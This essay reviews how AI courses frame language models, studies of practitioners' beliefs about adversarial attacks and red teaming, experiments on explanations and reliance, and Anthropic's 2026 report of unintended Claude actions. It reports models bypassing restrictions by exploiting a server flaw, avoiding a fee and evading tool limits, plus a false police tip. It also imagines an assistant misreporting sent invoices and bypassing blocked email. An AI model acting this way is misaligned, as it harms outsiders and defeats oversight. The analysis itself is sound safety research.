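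In January 2026 Microsoft still listed its lesson on securing agents as "Coming Soon", but it has since published the lesson as *Securing AI Agents with Cryptographic Receipts*. In the lesson's example, an AI travel agent has handled 50,000 bookings, and an auditor asks how to tell whether anyone has edited the logs. Students write a program that produces a signed record of each action. Each record also contains a hash of the previous record, which is a short code that changes if that record is changed. Students then alter one byte and see that verification fails.

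Microsoft says that a valid record doesn't prove that an action was right, that any software checked it against a policy, or that a person authorised it. Another gap matters for the auditor in the story. The company controls the signing key, so it could alter an old record and sign the whole sequence again, unless someone outside the company had kept a copy of the earlier hashes. Even so, students who finish the exercise will know how to make records of an agent's actions much harder to falsify, which is useful whichever view of the model they hold.

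OpenAI presents guardrails as optional, in the best practices at the end of its lesson. Developers "might want to include guardrails" to block manipulation and irrelevant requests, and these can be as simple as a sentence in the prompt. OpenAI also suggests checking the model's output, and gives a one-dollar car offer as an example. In one of the three sample applications, a support agent, a person can accept or reject the agent's suggestions. This is a better example for an email assistant than the poem, because the person judges what the agent proposes to do.

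The university course introduces restrictions while students are still building their first agents and has them attack applications before they reach the final tasks. Its paper doesn't describe an exercise in human approval. Salesforce mentions that attackers can send so many approval requests that reviewers start to "rubber-stamp" them, a problem such an exercise could cover.

### The case for simple pictures

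Teachers have good reasons to start with a simple explanation. A beginner who had to study neural networks first might never build anything, and building something is a good way to discover what the explanation leaves out. In *Understand AI models*, Copes writes, "We're here to use models, not build them," and then explains how a model continues "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". He adds that prediction is more than autocomplete. Panaversity's *What AI Actually Is* promises that three basic ideas, starting with text prediction, will make "two-thirds of AI's behavior" unsurprising. The fraction is surely rhetorical, but the general claim is reasonable for a chatbot, because someone who knows that a model produces plausible text has a reason to check its citations.

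Other teachers simplify more. Bergstrom and West, in *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, ask readers to finish a sentence about a horse and a cow returning home, and most people say "barn", as ChatGPT does. They conclude that language models are fundamentally autocomplete systems. Anthropic qualifies this picture for beginners in *What happens when you talk to AI?*, explaining that a model writes one word at a time but "doesn't think one word at a time". A sentence like this can keep readers from wrongly concluding that a system that predicts text can't plan.

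Anthropic's *AI Capabilities and Limitations* offers learners "a working mental model" based on four properties: next-token prediction, knowledge, working memory and steerability. Each property has a practical activity. According to Stanford University IT's summary, learners should then be able to look at a failure, name the property that caused it and choose a fix.

This would work well for an answer that relies on outdated knowledge. It is less helpful if an assistant has emailed invoices to the wrong company. A learner might reasonably blame steerability and write clearer instructions, but limiting who the assistant can email would be more reliable, and that limit isn't a property of the model.

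Someone who builds agents needs to know what the surrounding program does with the model's text. In *Lesson 10* of a course on agents, Osmani points out that a mistake that would give a chatbot's user a wrong answer might become a wrong action when an agent makes it. A lesson from the University of Virginia describes a simple program that runs tools for as long as the model's replies contain requests to use them. It stops when a reply contains only ordinary text, whether or not the task is done. A developer who pictures the agent as a conscientious assistant might accept a final message of "all invoices sent" without checking the outbox.

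Developers also need to measure failures on their own tasks, and some of the companies' longer materials teach this. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* advises developers to test the best available model first and see whether a smaller one is good enough. Learners in Anthropic's *Claude Platform 101* choose a model by running a small evaluation, according to Stanford University IT's *Claude Platform 101*. Anthropic's nine-hour developer course teaches prompt evaluation with generated test sets, according to Stanford University IT's *Building with the Claude API*. Generated tests are quick to produce, but someone still has to check the expected answers and add cases that the generator missed.

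The problem with Alfred's story is that nothing goes wrong. The coffee machine works, and he has everything he needs. Hugging Face could keep Alfred for beginners but add a second morning when the machine is broken and he has a key to the neighbour's kitchen. Learners would then have to decide what he should be allowed to do and write the code that stops him from doing anything else.

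## What security and machine-learning practitioners say they believe

Most people who start a course on language models already have some idea of what a model is, from working with other software, listening to colleagues or using a coding assistant. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed data scientists, developers, security staff and red teamers about what they think can go wrong. Most of the studies are small and rely on volunteers. None was designed to find out whether people hold the software, prediction or agent view, so the answers give only indirect evidence.

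### Keys, logins and poisoned data

Two of the studies describe practitioners before most of them worked with language models. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. (They date the interviews to 2019, probably by mistake, since they also write that the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to interview online.) Each participant described a machine-learning project, drew its stages on a shared digital whiteboard and marked where an attacker might strike. The researchers then described particular attacks and asked how each would apply to the project.

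Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit what a model learns or how it responds. In evasion, an attacker alters an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data. In membership inference, the attacker uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. None of these necessarily requires a break-in, because an attacker may need only a customer's ability to submit data and see the results.

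The participants kept bringing up break-ins when they discussed attacks on models. One said that evasion would require knowing how the company deployed its model and "which keys we use". Another thought membership inference was possible only for someone who had logged in to the company's computers. A third heard the word "backdoor" and thought of a malicious Python library. In machine-learning security, the word means a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model through its training data.

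But participants treated the two kinds of attack differently. They assumed that ordinary threats such as stolen passwords were real, but seven of the 15 doubted that anyone had the motive or ability to attack a model, and four thought protecting it was somebody else's job. Three had people checking the system's work, which makes some attacks harder, but they had introduced the checks for other reasons.

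Much of this software view is sound. Most participants described a chain of steps in which the model was only one part, while academic research tends to study a model alone. Someone who steals the system's keys may not need a clever attack on the model. But keys and logins can't be relied on to stop an attack that arrives as ordinary input. Carlos's email assistant had the same weakness, since both of its requests would have passed an identity check.

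In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, to learn why companies rarely defend against these attacks. Nearly half had never heard of the attacks, and only one had put a defence in place. One participant, whose company let outsiders query its models over the internet, believed that an attacker could feed a model misleading inputs only after getting deep into the company's own systems. In fact, anyone who could send the model a query could try.

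Towards the end of each interview, the researchers defined adversarial machine learning and gave several examples. Some participants immediately misunderstood the explanation and needed a detailed discussion to correct the misunderstanding. Anyone who teaches prompt injection with a definition and one example can probably expect some students to misunderstand it too.

### Learning a model by running it

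For *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 developers who had built software around prompts, five of them for AI agents. The median participant had programmed for eight and a half years and written ten such prompts. Seventeen had their latest prompt in front of them during the interview, which makes errors of memory less likely.

The developers all built their understanding of the model by trial and error. They ran a prompt, guessed why the model had produced the results, changed the prompt and ran it again. Someone new to an ordinary program can read its code or ask its author, but these developers had no equivalent for the model. Eleven said they weren't always confident in their understanding. One had never felt able to predict a model's behaviour and didn't expect that to change.

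Their conclusions sometimes conflicted. Nine developers put worked examples in their prompts to get better answers, while three believed that a model would imitate them too closely. Both groups could be right, because each developer had learned about one model doing one task. Another developer asked for explanations of code that a sixth-grader could understand, and found them too long. The explanations became shorter "for some reason" when the developer added that sixth-graders don't like reading.

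To stop a model from revealing its prompt, one developer wrote in the prompt that a leak would cause "great career harm", and described this as bullying GPT. Microsoft's course teaches attackers to use the same kind of appeal. Such an appeal is no stronger as a defence than any other instruction in a prompt.

Five participants asked the model to explain its own answers and felt that this helped. Liang and colleagues point out that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached the answer. A developer could therefore fix the cause the model gave for an error and leave the real cause in place.

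Trial and error suits the prediction view because it treats a model's behaviour as something to measure. But Liang and colleagues found it rapid and unsystematic, and a few quick trials can easily miss a rare failure. Trials also can't show how an agent reacts to a blocked tool if the developer never blocks one.

Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, interviewed 27 software professionals, including eight security experts, between July 2023 and March 2024, and analysed 190 Reddit posts and comments. Participants generally said they distrusted the security of the assistants' suggestions. They still reported using the assistants for security-critical work, and checking the suggestions much as they would check code written by a person.

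That is a good habit for code, because a reviewer can read it before anyone runs it. It protects less against an agent, which may send an email before anyone has reviewed it. People may also overstate how careful they are. Klemmer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but believed it was more secure.

### Fortresses, cakes and captives

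For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They included a penetration tester, several research scientists, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun.

The researchers collected the metaphors that participants used and grouped them by what each implied about the model. The most common group described it as a fortress, with walls to get around and backdoors to find. This is close to the software view, since a builder can repair a hole in a wall. The next most common group described the model as an object that someone could push or back into a corner. Two participants said developers had "baked" morality into the model, which is a reasonable description of post-training.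 One talked about subjugating agents, which is closer to the agent view, and asked the researchers not to attribute the remark by name.

Some participants used several of these metaphors. One spoke of both getting to the other side of a barrier and baked-in morality. Another spoke of pushing the model, hijacking it and gradient descent, the mathematical procedure used to train it. A metaphor is weak evidence of what someone believes, because people say that a car refuses to start without thinking it has motives. But Inie and colleagues note that metaphors can influence people's reasoning without their noticing. Someone who thinks of the model as a fortress might look for a hole and expect the danger to end once someone fills it.

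Others gave up on explaining the model. One participant liked to call prompts spells and models demons, partly to avoid believing too much in their own theories. The same person rejected the word "toolbox" for their methods, because people know what a tool does, and preferred "pile of powders and potions". Inie and colleagues call this the alchemist mindset. It accurately reflects how little anyone knew at the time, but it gives no reason to expect a defence that worked yesterday to work tomorrow. Careful records would help. Most participants kept none, though many thought they should.

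The practitioners did worry about harm that nobody intended, such as false information, biased answers and violent content shown to children. All their examples of this were things a model might write. Their clearest example of physical harm was a robot that someone had deliberately prompted to injure a person. Few language models could take actions at the time, so their examples reflect the systems they had used as much as what they could imagine.

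By 2026 red teaming had become an academic speciality. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people, 15 of them PhD students, who create or reuse collections of prompts for testing models. Twenty described red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and judged their work by how often attacks succeeded and how much of the space they covered. The other two described it as detecting objectionable content, with labels that defined in advance which answers were harmful.

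Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to participants' training. They trace the search view to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and the detection view to natural language processing, the computational study of language. Their participant list only partly supports this. Both people with the detection view listed natural language processing as their expertise, but so did three with the search view, and only two of the 22 participants listed reinforcement learning.

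Nineteen of the 22 worked on single prompts rather than longer conversations. A single prompt can show whether a model will answer a forbidden question, but not whether an assistant will try a calendar invitation after software has blocked its email, because that takes at least two steps. The researchers excluded people whose work concerned security exploits or code generation, so those who test agents may well do it differently.

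Companies also give red teaming work to people from other professions. The 17 participants in *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming in China, included product managers, outsourced testers and a specialist in crisis management.

### Security background and concern

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Those who reported knowing more about attacks on machine learning were also more concerned about particular attacks. The respondents probably knew more than most practitioners, because several people the researchers contacted declined, saying that they didn't know enough or that the topic didn't concern them.

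Grosse and colleagues also found that participants conflated security, which concerns failures that an attacker causes, with safety, which concerns failures that happen without an attacker. CompTIA mixes the two in the same way by listing hallucinations among the attacks in its exam objectives.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a much smaller survey for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They recruited 12 professionals through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for their university's alumni. They ran six tests of whether concern about attacks on machine learning was associated with education or work experience in security, privacy and machine learning. The associations with security education, security work and privacy education were statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* < 0.05).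 Neither test for machine learning was significant, though one came close (*p* = 0.056).

A *p*-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real association. With six independent tests and no real associations, the chance that at least one would fall below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. It would be somewhat lower here, because the test that Kakkad and colleagues used produces fewer false positives than the threshold allows when samples are small. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0083. The privacy result, at 0.001, is below this corrected threshold, but the two security results, at 0.017 and 0.035, are above it.

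With 12 people, a single answer can also decide whether a result is significant. Suppose seven have studied security and five haven't, and that six of the seven say they are concerned about attacks but none of the five do. The same test gives *p* = 0.015. If one of the five had also said they were concerned, it would give 0.072, and the result would no longer be significant.

Even a firm association wouldn't show that security training makes people worry, since people who already worry about attacks may choose to study security. We also can't tell from people's concern what they expect a model to do. Kakkad and colleagues conclude that machine-learning engineers need more security education, which is reasonable advice, but their survey adds little evidence for it.

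They also built two capture-the-flag challenges on poisoning, in which students attack a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. In one, students attack a chatbot whose conversations are added to its training data, supplying harmless-looking examples that change how the model classifies something else. The exercise could help students distinguish poisoning from prompt injection, which PortSwigger's lessons group together. Students at Carnegie Mellon University answered a survey about the challenges, and the researchers concluded that this kind of teaching interests students in the subject. Testing what students learned would require having them find the poisoned data in a system they hadn't seen before.

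### Training, profession or daily use

Daily use is the best-supported source of practitioners' beliefs about language models. All the developers Liang and colleagues studied learned what to expect from the models by using them, and Inie and colleagues heard a similar account from a member of a professional red team. That team started with an academic framework, learned in professional training, for attacking models that output a number. When the output became text, the team started over and tried the experiments people were sharing on Twitter.

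The evidence about profession is more mixed. The participants who answered questions about models by talking about keys and logins were probably drawing on their knowledge of ordinary security. But the four of Bieringer and colleagues' 15 participants who worked in cybersecurity had differing views. One had designed a system with attacks on the model in mind, while another couldn't yet imagine how evasion would apply in real life.

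Formal training has the weakest support, partly because few participants had received any on this subject. None of Mink and colleagues' 21 participants had come across adversarial machine learning in an online course. Some had taken security training, including Security+ from CompTIA, which did not yet offer its AI security exam. They reported learning about passwords, phishing and access to data, but nothing about attacks on models.

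Three of the 21 had come across the topic at university. Each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a concrete defence for the data or the model. Two said their courses had relied heavily on research papers, and the third remembered two or three lectures on data privacy. This is the closest any of these studies comes to linking what practitioners know to what they were taught. But the evidence is only three people's recollections, with no test from before the courses, and the researchers don't name the courses.

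People who have attended lectures on adversarial machine learning may still misunderstand it. In Bieringer and colleagues' study, the only participant who reported completing such lectures thought a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure. Another, who reported no training in the subject, correctly explained that someone could copy a model by sending it 100,000 images and collecting the answers. Among the developers in Liang and colleagues' study, one mentioned online courses as a source, and six doubted that outside advice of any kind had improved their prompts.

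No study here traces a practitioner's belief to a particular course. That would require asking students the same questions before and after the course, and also asking similar people who hadn't taken it. Researchers have run randomised experiments of this sort on how explanations of AI affect members of the public. A training company could start by telling its students about the assistant that leaked the invoices, once before the first lab and once after the last, and asking each time what they would check first.

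## Experiments on how an explanation changes beliefs and behaviour

Researchers who worry that people rely too heavily on AI often recommend teaching them how it works, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) does. A few experiments have tested whether an explanation changes what people believe or do. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different explanation of a model, and then compare the groups. Random assignment should spread people's existing ideas about evenly across the groups, so any difference between them probably comes from the explanation.

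### Machine, tool or companion

In November 2024 Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three videos about language models, or no video. They based the design on Dennett's stances. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three had the same narrator and similar openings, endings and accounts of how models learn from data. The machine video explained next-word prediction, using a sentence about a favourite summer activity that a model might finish with "beach" or "mountains". The tool video listed uses for a model and gave tips on writing requests. The companion video compared talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", and drew the model as a robot instead of a box.

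Participants then rated how capable current models were of 40 things, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired, on a scale from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The average rating was 2.76 in the companion group and 2.40 in the other three groups combined. The overall averages are low partly because physiological capacities scored about 1.1 in every group. The companion group gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so participants weren't just repeating what they had heard.

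The machine and tool videos had no such effect, perhaps because most people already thought of a model as some kind of machine. But watching any video made people more confident in their ratings (4.95 against 4.47 on another seven-point scale), even though the average rating barely moved (2.51 against 2.44, not a significant difference). Students who feel more confident after a course may likewise have only become surer of what they already thought, so their confidence alone doesn't show that the course changed their understanding.

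People who had watched the tool video also trusted models' outputs more than those who had watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31). The tool video described what a model could do, while the companion video praised a model's warmth. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, offer a likely reason for the difference. They had 115 people talk to chatbots and, for about half of the participants, varied how warm and how competent the chatbot was. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, while competence had no significant effect on that. Trust depended mainly on competence, rising by 2.3 points out of seven from the least to the most competent version, compared with 0.6 for warmth.

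The tool and machine videos also made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.39 and 5.15, against 4.70 with no video). The machine video had this effect even though it explained that chance plays a part in choosing each word. This confidence may be justified for someone drafting a letter, but it is riskier to teach it to someone who will connect a model to a company's email.

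### Answers that contradict themselves

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos changed what people did. They recruited 604 new people and showed them the same videos, except for one group that again saw none. Everyone answered eight obscure questions, such as whether a cockroach or a moon jellyfish went into space first, with help from an invented model called Theta. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written Theta's answers in advance. Half of the answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves, in all four combinations. One contradictory answer was that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the government had completely banned diving there, then that licensed companies ran dives.

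The researchers measured reliance by how often a participant's answer matched Theta's. Answers matched 74% to 77% of the time across the four groups, with no significant difference between them. The companion video again raised people's ratings of what models are capable of, but it didn't increase their reliance on Theta.

Everyone relied less on Theta when it contradicted itself, but people who had watched the machine video reduced their reliance more. The overall figures don't show this interaction. The figures below for the other three groups are calculated from the averages Chen and colleagues published.

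| Group | Agreed with consistent answers | Agreed with self-contradictory answers | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine video | 87% | 57% | 30 points |
| Other three groups | about 84% | about 64% | about 20 points |

The machine group agreed slightly more with consistent answers and less with contradictory ones, so its overall average was the same as everyone else's. Chen and colleagues had registered this analysis in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely.

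The extra caution didn't necessarily help participants answer correctly. By design, Theta's contradictory answers were correct as often as its consistent ones, and participants as a whole got about 45% of the questions right in both cases. Noticing contradictions is still a good habit, because in ordinary use a contradiction is probably a better warning sign than it was here. But it doesn't help people detect false statements that are consistent. For example, if an email assistant falsely reports that it has sent every invoice, its report may contain no contradiction to notice. Participants agreed with Theta 80% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 71% when it was right, though the difference fell just short of significance and may have arisen because the true answers were surprising.

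Using Theta may also have changed what people believed. Some participants rated models' capacities before using Theta to answer questions, and others rated them afterwards. In the companion group, the average cognitive rating was 5.83 among those who rated first and 5.41 among those who had already used Theta. In the tool group, the averages were 5.33 and 4.79. These gaps are about as large as the companion video's effect on cognitive ratings in the first experiment. The difference wasn't significant across all the video groups, so the result is tentative, but it agrees with what developers told Liang and colleagues about learning from use. If it holds up, a course's exercises could easily affect students' beliefs about models more than its definition of a model does.

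### Playing the part of a model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a more thorough version of the prediction view. In LLMimic, their tutorial of about 15 minutes, the learner plays a model in training. Learners first choose likely next tokens, then imitate sample answers, then pick whichever of two acceptable answers a scoring program rates higher. A number shows whether each choice has made the "model" better or worse. The last two stages are post-training, which Chen's machine video leaves out.

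The researchers randomly assigned 274 people to LLMimic or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to an AI agent that tried to influence a decision. One agent asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money without naming any cause, and a third helped choose a hotel while promoting some as "featured". Participants knew they wouldn't lose real money, but the researchers asked them to act as if they would.

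The agents persuaded 59% of the people who had watched the history video and 48% of those who had used LLMimic, a drop of 11 percentage points, or roughly a fifth. Fan and colleagues report this as a 42% fall in the odds of being persuaded, which is not the same as a 42% fall in the share of people persuaded. The odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded, or 79/54 = 1.46 in the video group and 68/73 = 0.93 in the LLMimic group. Dividing 0.93 by 1.46 gives 0.64, and adjusting for differences such as education and experience with AI lowers this to 0.58, a 42% fall.

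Even that figure is uncertain. When the analysis accounts for which agent people met, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99, so the true effect could be very large or close to nothing. Fan and colleagues also left out 39 people who failed a later attention check or exceeded the limit on conversation length. The result is so close to the threshold for statistical significance that a few different decisions could have put it on either side.

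General distrust of AI doesn't seem to explain the difference, because trust fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 4.91 to 4.54 after the history video and from 5.13 to 4.70 after LLMimic. What people thought they had learned doesn't seem to explain it either. The LLMimic group rated its own knowledge of AI higher, but those ratings didn't predict who would resist persuasion. The group also didn't rate itself significantly better at keeping AI from influencing its decisions, although the agents persuaded fewer of its members.

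A simpler explanation is that LLMimic also taught people about persuasion. It included examples of manipulative language, had learners write persuasive messages about losing weight, and showed how models use emotional appeals and personal details. Someone who has just practised these techniques might spot them a few minutes later without understanding how models are trained. Testing this would require comparing LLMimic with a version that left this material out, and perhaps with a lesson on human salespeople.

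The resistance also wasn't very selective. Fewer people gave in to the agent that wanted money for no reason (26% against 32%), but fewer also donated to the charity (69% against 76%), and the largest drop was for the hotels (45% against 60%). This matters for supervision because an assistant that asks permission to send an email also gives the reasons to approve it. A reviewer who refuses more requests of every kind will stop some bad ones but will also delay useful work.

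### Ten answers instead of one

Swoopes and colleagues let people see that a model's output varies instead of explaining it to them. Each of the 19 participants, all current or former university students, considered one question throughout and saw three displays: a single answer, ten answers, and another ten with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. The researchers told participants to imagine asking the question on ten separate occasions. They used a temperature of 1 so that the answers would visibly differ, and varied the order of the displays. After each display, participants rated their workload, their trust in the model and how human it seemed.

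The displays made no significant difference to trust, workload or how human the model seemed. Each participant saw every display, which is efficient for a small study because it compares people with themselves. But someone who has already seen ten conflicting answers may see a single answer differently afterwards, which could hide an effect. Most participants were on computer science programmes, and the group was less inclined than most people to see human qualities in things, so the display had little room to make the model seem less human.

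The interviews are more useful because they show people drawing opposite conclusions from the same kind of variation in answers. One participant decided from conflicting answers to the puzzle about brothers that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another thought that a range of answers about who invented the lightbulb showed how knowledgeable the model was. One found the variety "very lifelike", and another pointed out that a person asked the same question ten times would also vary their answers. One participant wondered whether they knew what the system would do next time and answered "Absolutely not", which is probably what a teacher would want a student to learn. The others would have needed some help to reach that conclusion, so a lab that has students run a prompt ten times should also ask them to predict the eleventh result.

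### A new label on the same output

A description can change how much people use a model's output even when the output stays the same. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short essays with an AI that suggested text. Some of them first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values on subjects such as religion and trust, which the researchers had made by asking GPT-4o 15 survey questions. Most of the AI's suggestions had nothing to do with those values, but people who had seen the chart let the AI write an average of 20% less of their essays.

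Chen's videos had no such effect on overall reliance. The tasks were quite different, but one possible reason is that the chart gave people grounds to question the particular text they were reading, since an essay about a favourite holiday involves values. Thinking of a model as a machine or a friend gives people little help in judging a factual answer, such as the date a jellyfish went into space.

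*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a test on professionals. In the experiment, 813 managers in finance and human resources had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. All the managers in a field received the same documents, but some believed an AI tool had drafted them, some an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, and some a human employee called Alex. On average, the label did not significantly affect how well they reviewed the documents.

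The label did seem to matter to managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, as 23% had said in a larger, earlier survey. Among these managers, replacing "AI tool" with "AI employee" lowered the review score from 0.44 to about 0.37, a fall of 16%, and raised requests for someone else to check the work from 50% to about 72%. The managers also assigned less of the responsibility to themselves and more to the AI. A manager quoted in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* described the same habit at an organisation with an agent named Kevin, where people respond to an error by asking why Kevin made a mistake.

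The MIT article says that these managers reduced their "monitoring intensity" by 16%. Despite its name, this score measures accuracy, by combining the share of errors that a manager caught with the share of flagged passages that really were errors. Both shares fell, but that could happen even if the managers were trying hard.

This result calls for caution, partly because the affected group was small. If it made up 23% of the 813 people, it had about 190 members, or a little over 60 for each label. Wiles and colleagues randomised the labels, but organisations chose whether to put AI on the chart, and those that did may differ in other ways. The researchers checked managers' use of AI, industry and company size, and none of these reproduced the pattern. If the result is real, a label has more effect when it matches how people's workplaces already treat AI. A course that calls a model an "agent"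 might then affect students differently depending on how their workplaces treat AI.

### From the public to practitioners

These experiments show that a short explanation can change beliefs and sometimes behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence of how a security or developer course affects its students. Chen and colleagues excluded anyone with programming experience, or with a degree or job related to computer science. Their first experiment also excluded people with more than basic knowledge of AI, and their second excluded people who used language models more than twice a week. By contrast, SANS expects students on its advanced course to know coding assistants already. Practitioners might ignore a five-minute video because they have firmer views, or they might get more out of it because they can connect it to their work.

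The videos also don't match the three views very well. A companion cares about the user, while a model on the agent view may have goals the user doesn't share, so seeing a model as a companion could make someone less watchful when the agent view would make them more so. Chen's survey asked whether models can have intentions, but a person could answer 7 without expecting an assistant to try a calendar invitation when software blocks its email. The tool video doesn't match the software view because it doesn't cover permissions or bugs. The machine video is close to the prediction view, but it leaves out post-training, so it can't explain why a model usually refuses a harmful request.

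Chen, Fan and Swoopes all measured effects within the same session, but a course's effects need to last longer. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested students on a science task two days after a school workshop on AI, and those who had attended handled a model better. But the researchers assigned students by class timetable instead of individually at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks. They judged false claims much more accurately while an AI was helping them, but their accuracy without it declined over the four weeks. That study tested help from a chatbot and not an explanation of one, but it suggests that a gain during a lesson may not last.

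No one in these experiments granted a permission or stopped an action that was under way. The managers who reviewed documents came closest, but the work they reviewed was already finished. Supervision is becoming a larger part of the job for many practitioners. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) found that 82% of the professional engineers they studied reported spending less time writing code, and that their work was shifting towards directing, evaluating and correcting AI output.

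### The missing experiment

A better experiment would recruit working developers and security staff and randomly assign each to one of four lessons of equal length. Three would explain the same email assistant, using the software view, the prediction view or the agent view. The fourth would cover something unrelated, such as the history of email. All four would give the same facts about what the assistant can access. Half the people in each group would also get a one-page checklist of defences, such as limiting who the assistant can write to. Without this split, a lesson might appear to work only because it came with better advice, which is the problem with LLMimic. The split would also show whether the explanation still matters once people have the checklist.

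Everyone would then supervise the assistant in a simulated company. They would set its permissions, choose a few tests from a longer list, and go through a recorded day of its actions, approving or stopping each one. Using a recording means that everyone sees the same actions. Three of the actions would be failures:

- The assistant follows an instruction hidden in a stranger's email.
- It reports that it has sent all the invoices when two are still in the drafts folder.
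- After software blocks a message to an outside address, it puts the same figures in a calendar invitation.

The recording would also need some harmless actions that look odd, such as an invitation to an outside accountant whom the user wanted to meet. Otherwise a person could get a perfect score by stopping every action. *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, the AEA RCT Registry entry for the experiment with managers, lists error detection, requests for further review and confidence in signing off among its outcomes. All three would be worth measuring here, along with the permissions people granted.

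The researchers should write down what they expect before they start. If the three views have the effects this comparison of courses suggests, people taught the software view should set the tightest permissions, those taught the prediction view should be the most likely to check the drafts folder, and those taught the agent view should be the most likely to catch the calendar invitation. If all the groups do equally well on all three failures, the choice of explanation matters less than teachers might think. If the agent group catches the bad invitation but also stops the harmless one, the lesson has made people more suspicious without making them better at telling harmful invitations from harmless ones. The researchers should report each failure separately, because a single total would favour the view best suited to the failures that appeared most often in the experiment.

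A month later, the same people should supervise a different product, perhaps a coding assistant, without another lesson. This would test whether they had learned about language models in general or only about the first product.

The number of people needed depends on how large an effect is worth finding. Suppose a proportion *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of another catch the calendar invitation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

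$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

people. If the proportions are 50% and 70%, that is about 90 in each group, or 360 altogether. If they are 50% and 60%, it is about 385 in each group, or more than 1,500. Correcting for comparisons between several groups would raise both figures, as would allowing for people who don't return after a month. Wiles and colleagues analysed results from 813 managers, so an experiment large enough to find the bigger effect is realistic.

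## Failures with no attacker: the agent actions Anthropic reported in 2026

Until someone runs such an experiment, real incidents offer a rougher test of the three views. Incidents with no attacker are especially useful because most security courses train students to look for one. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several, in which Claude models took unrequested actions on other people's websites while working on tasks from Anthropic's own tests and staff.

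### A tip about an unsolved murder

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was visiting randomly chosen web pages, inventing an example task for each and carrying it out. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

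Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the page contained no description of the killer. It also quotes the model's instructions, which told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

The tip did little damage. It never reached police, who later found it marked as spam in the website's records, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

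### Ways round a restriction

Most of the other cases fit a pattern Anthropic calls "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task as given "works around a restriction instead of stopping". One model couldn't reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it used a flaw in the university's server to run its own commands there. Another, helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, got data from a state agency without paying the agency's fee. In other cases, models indirectly got around the limits of their own web-fetching tool.

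These cases resemble that of the email assistant that puts invoices in a calendar invitation after software blocks its email. The main difference is that some of the restrictions here protected outsiders, who had no say in the test.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and the behaviour much less severe than in incidents it had reported earlier in the year. In those incidents, Claude models doing hacking exercises had broken into real computer systems.

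### Seventy-two days

A disclosure by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its records in July. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that the company first examined hacking tests that were supposed to be offline. It then widened the search to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It looked for serious break-ins first and milder cases later.

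Anthropic found the false tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. Accounts differ on whether the company told the police on October 7 or October 8. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

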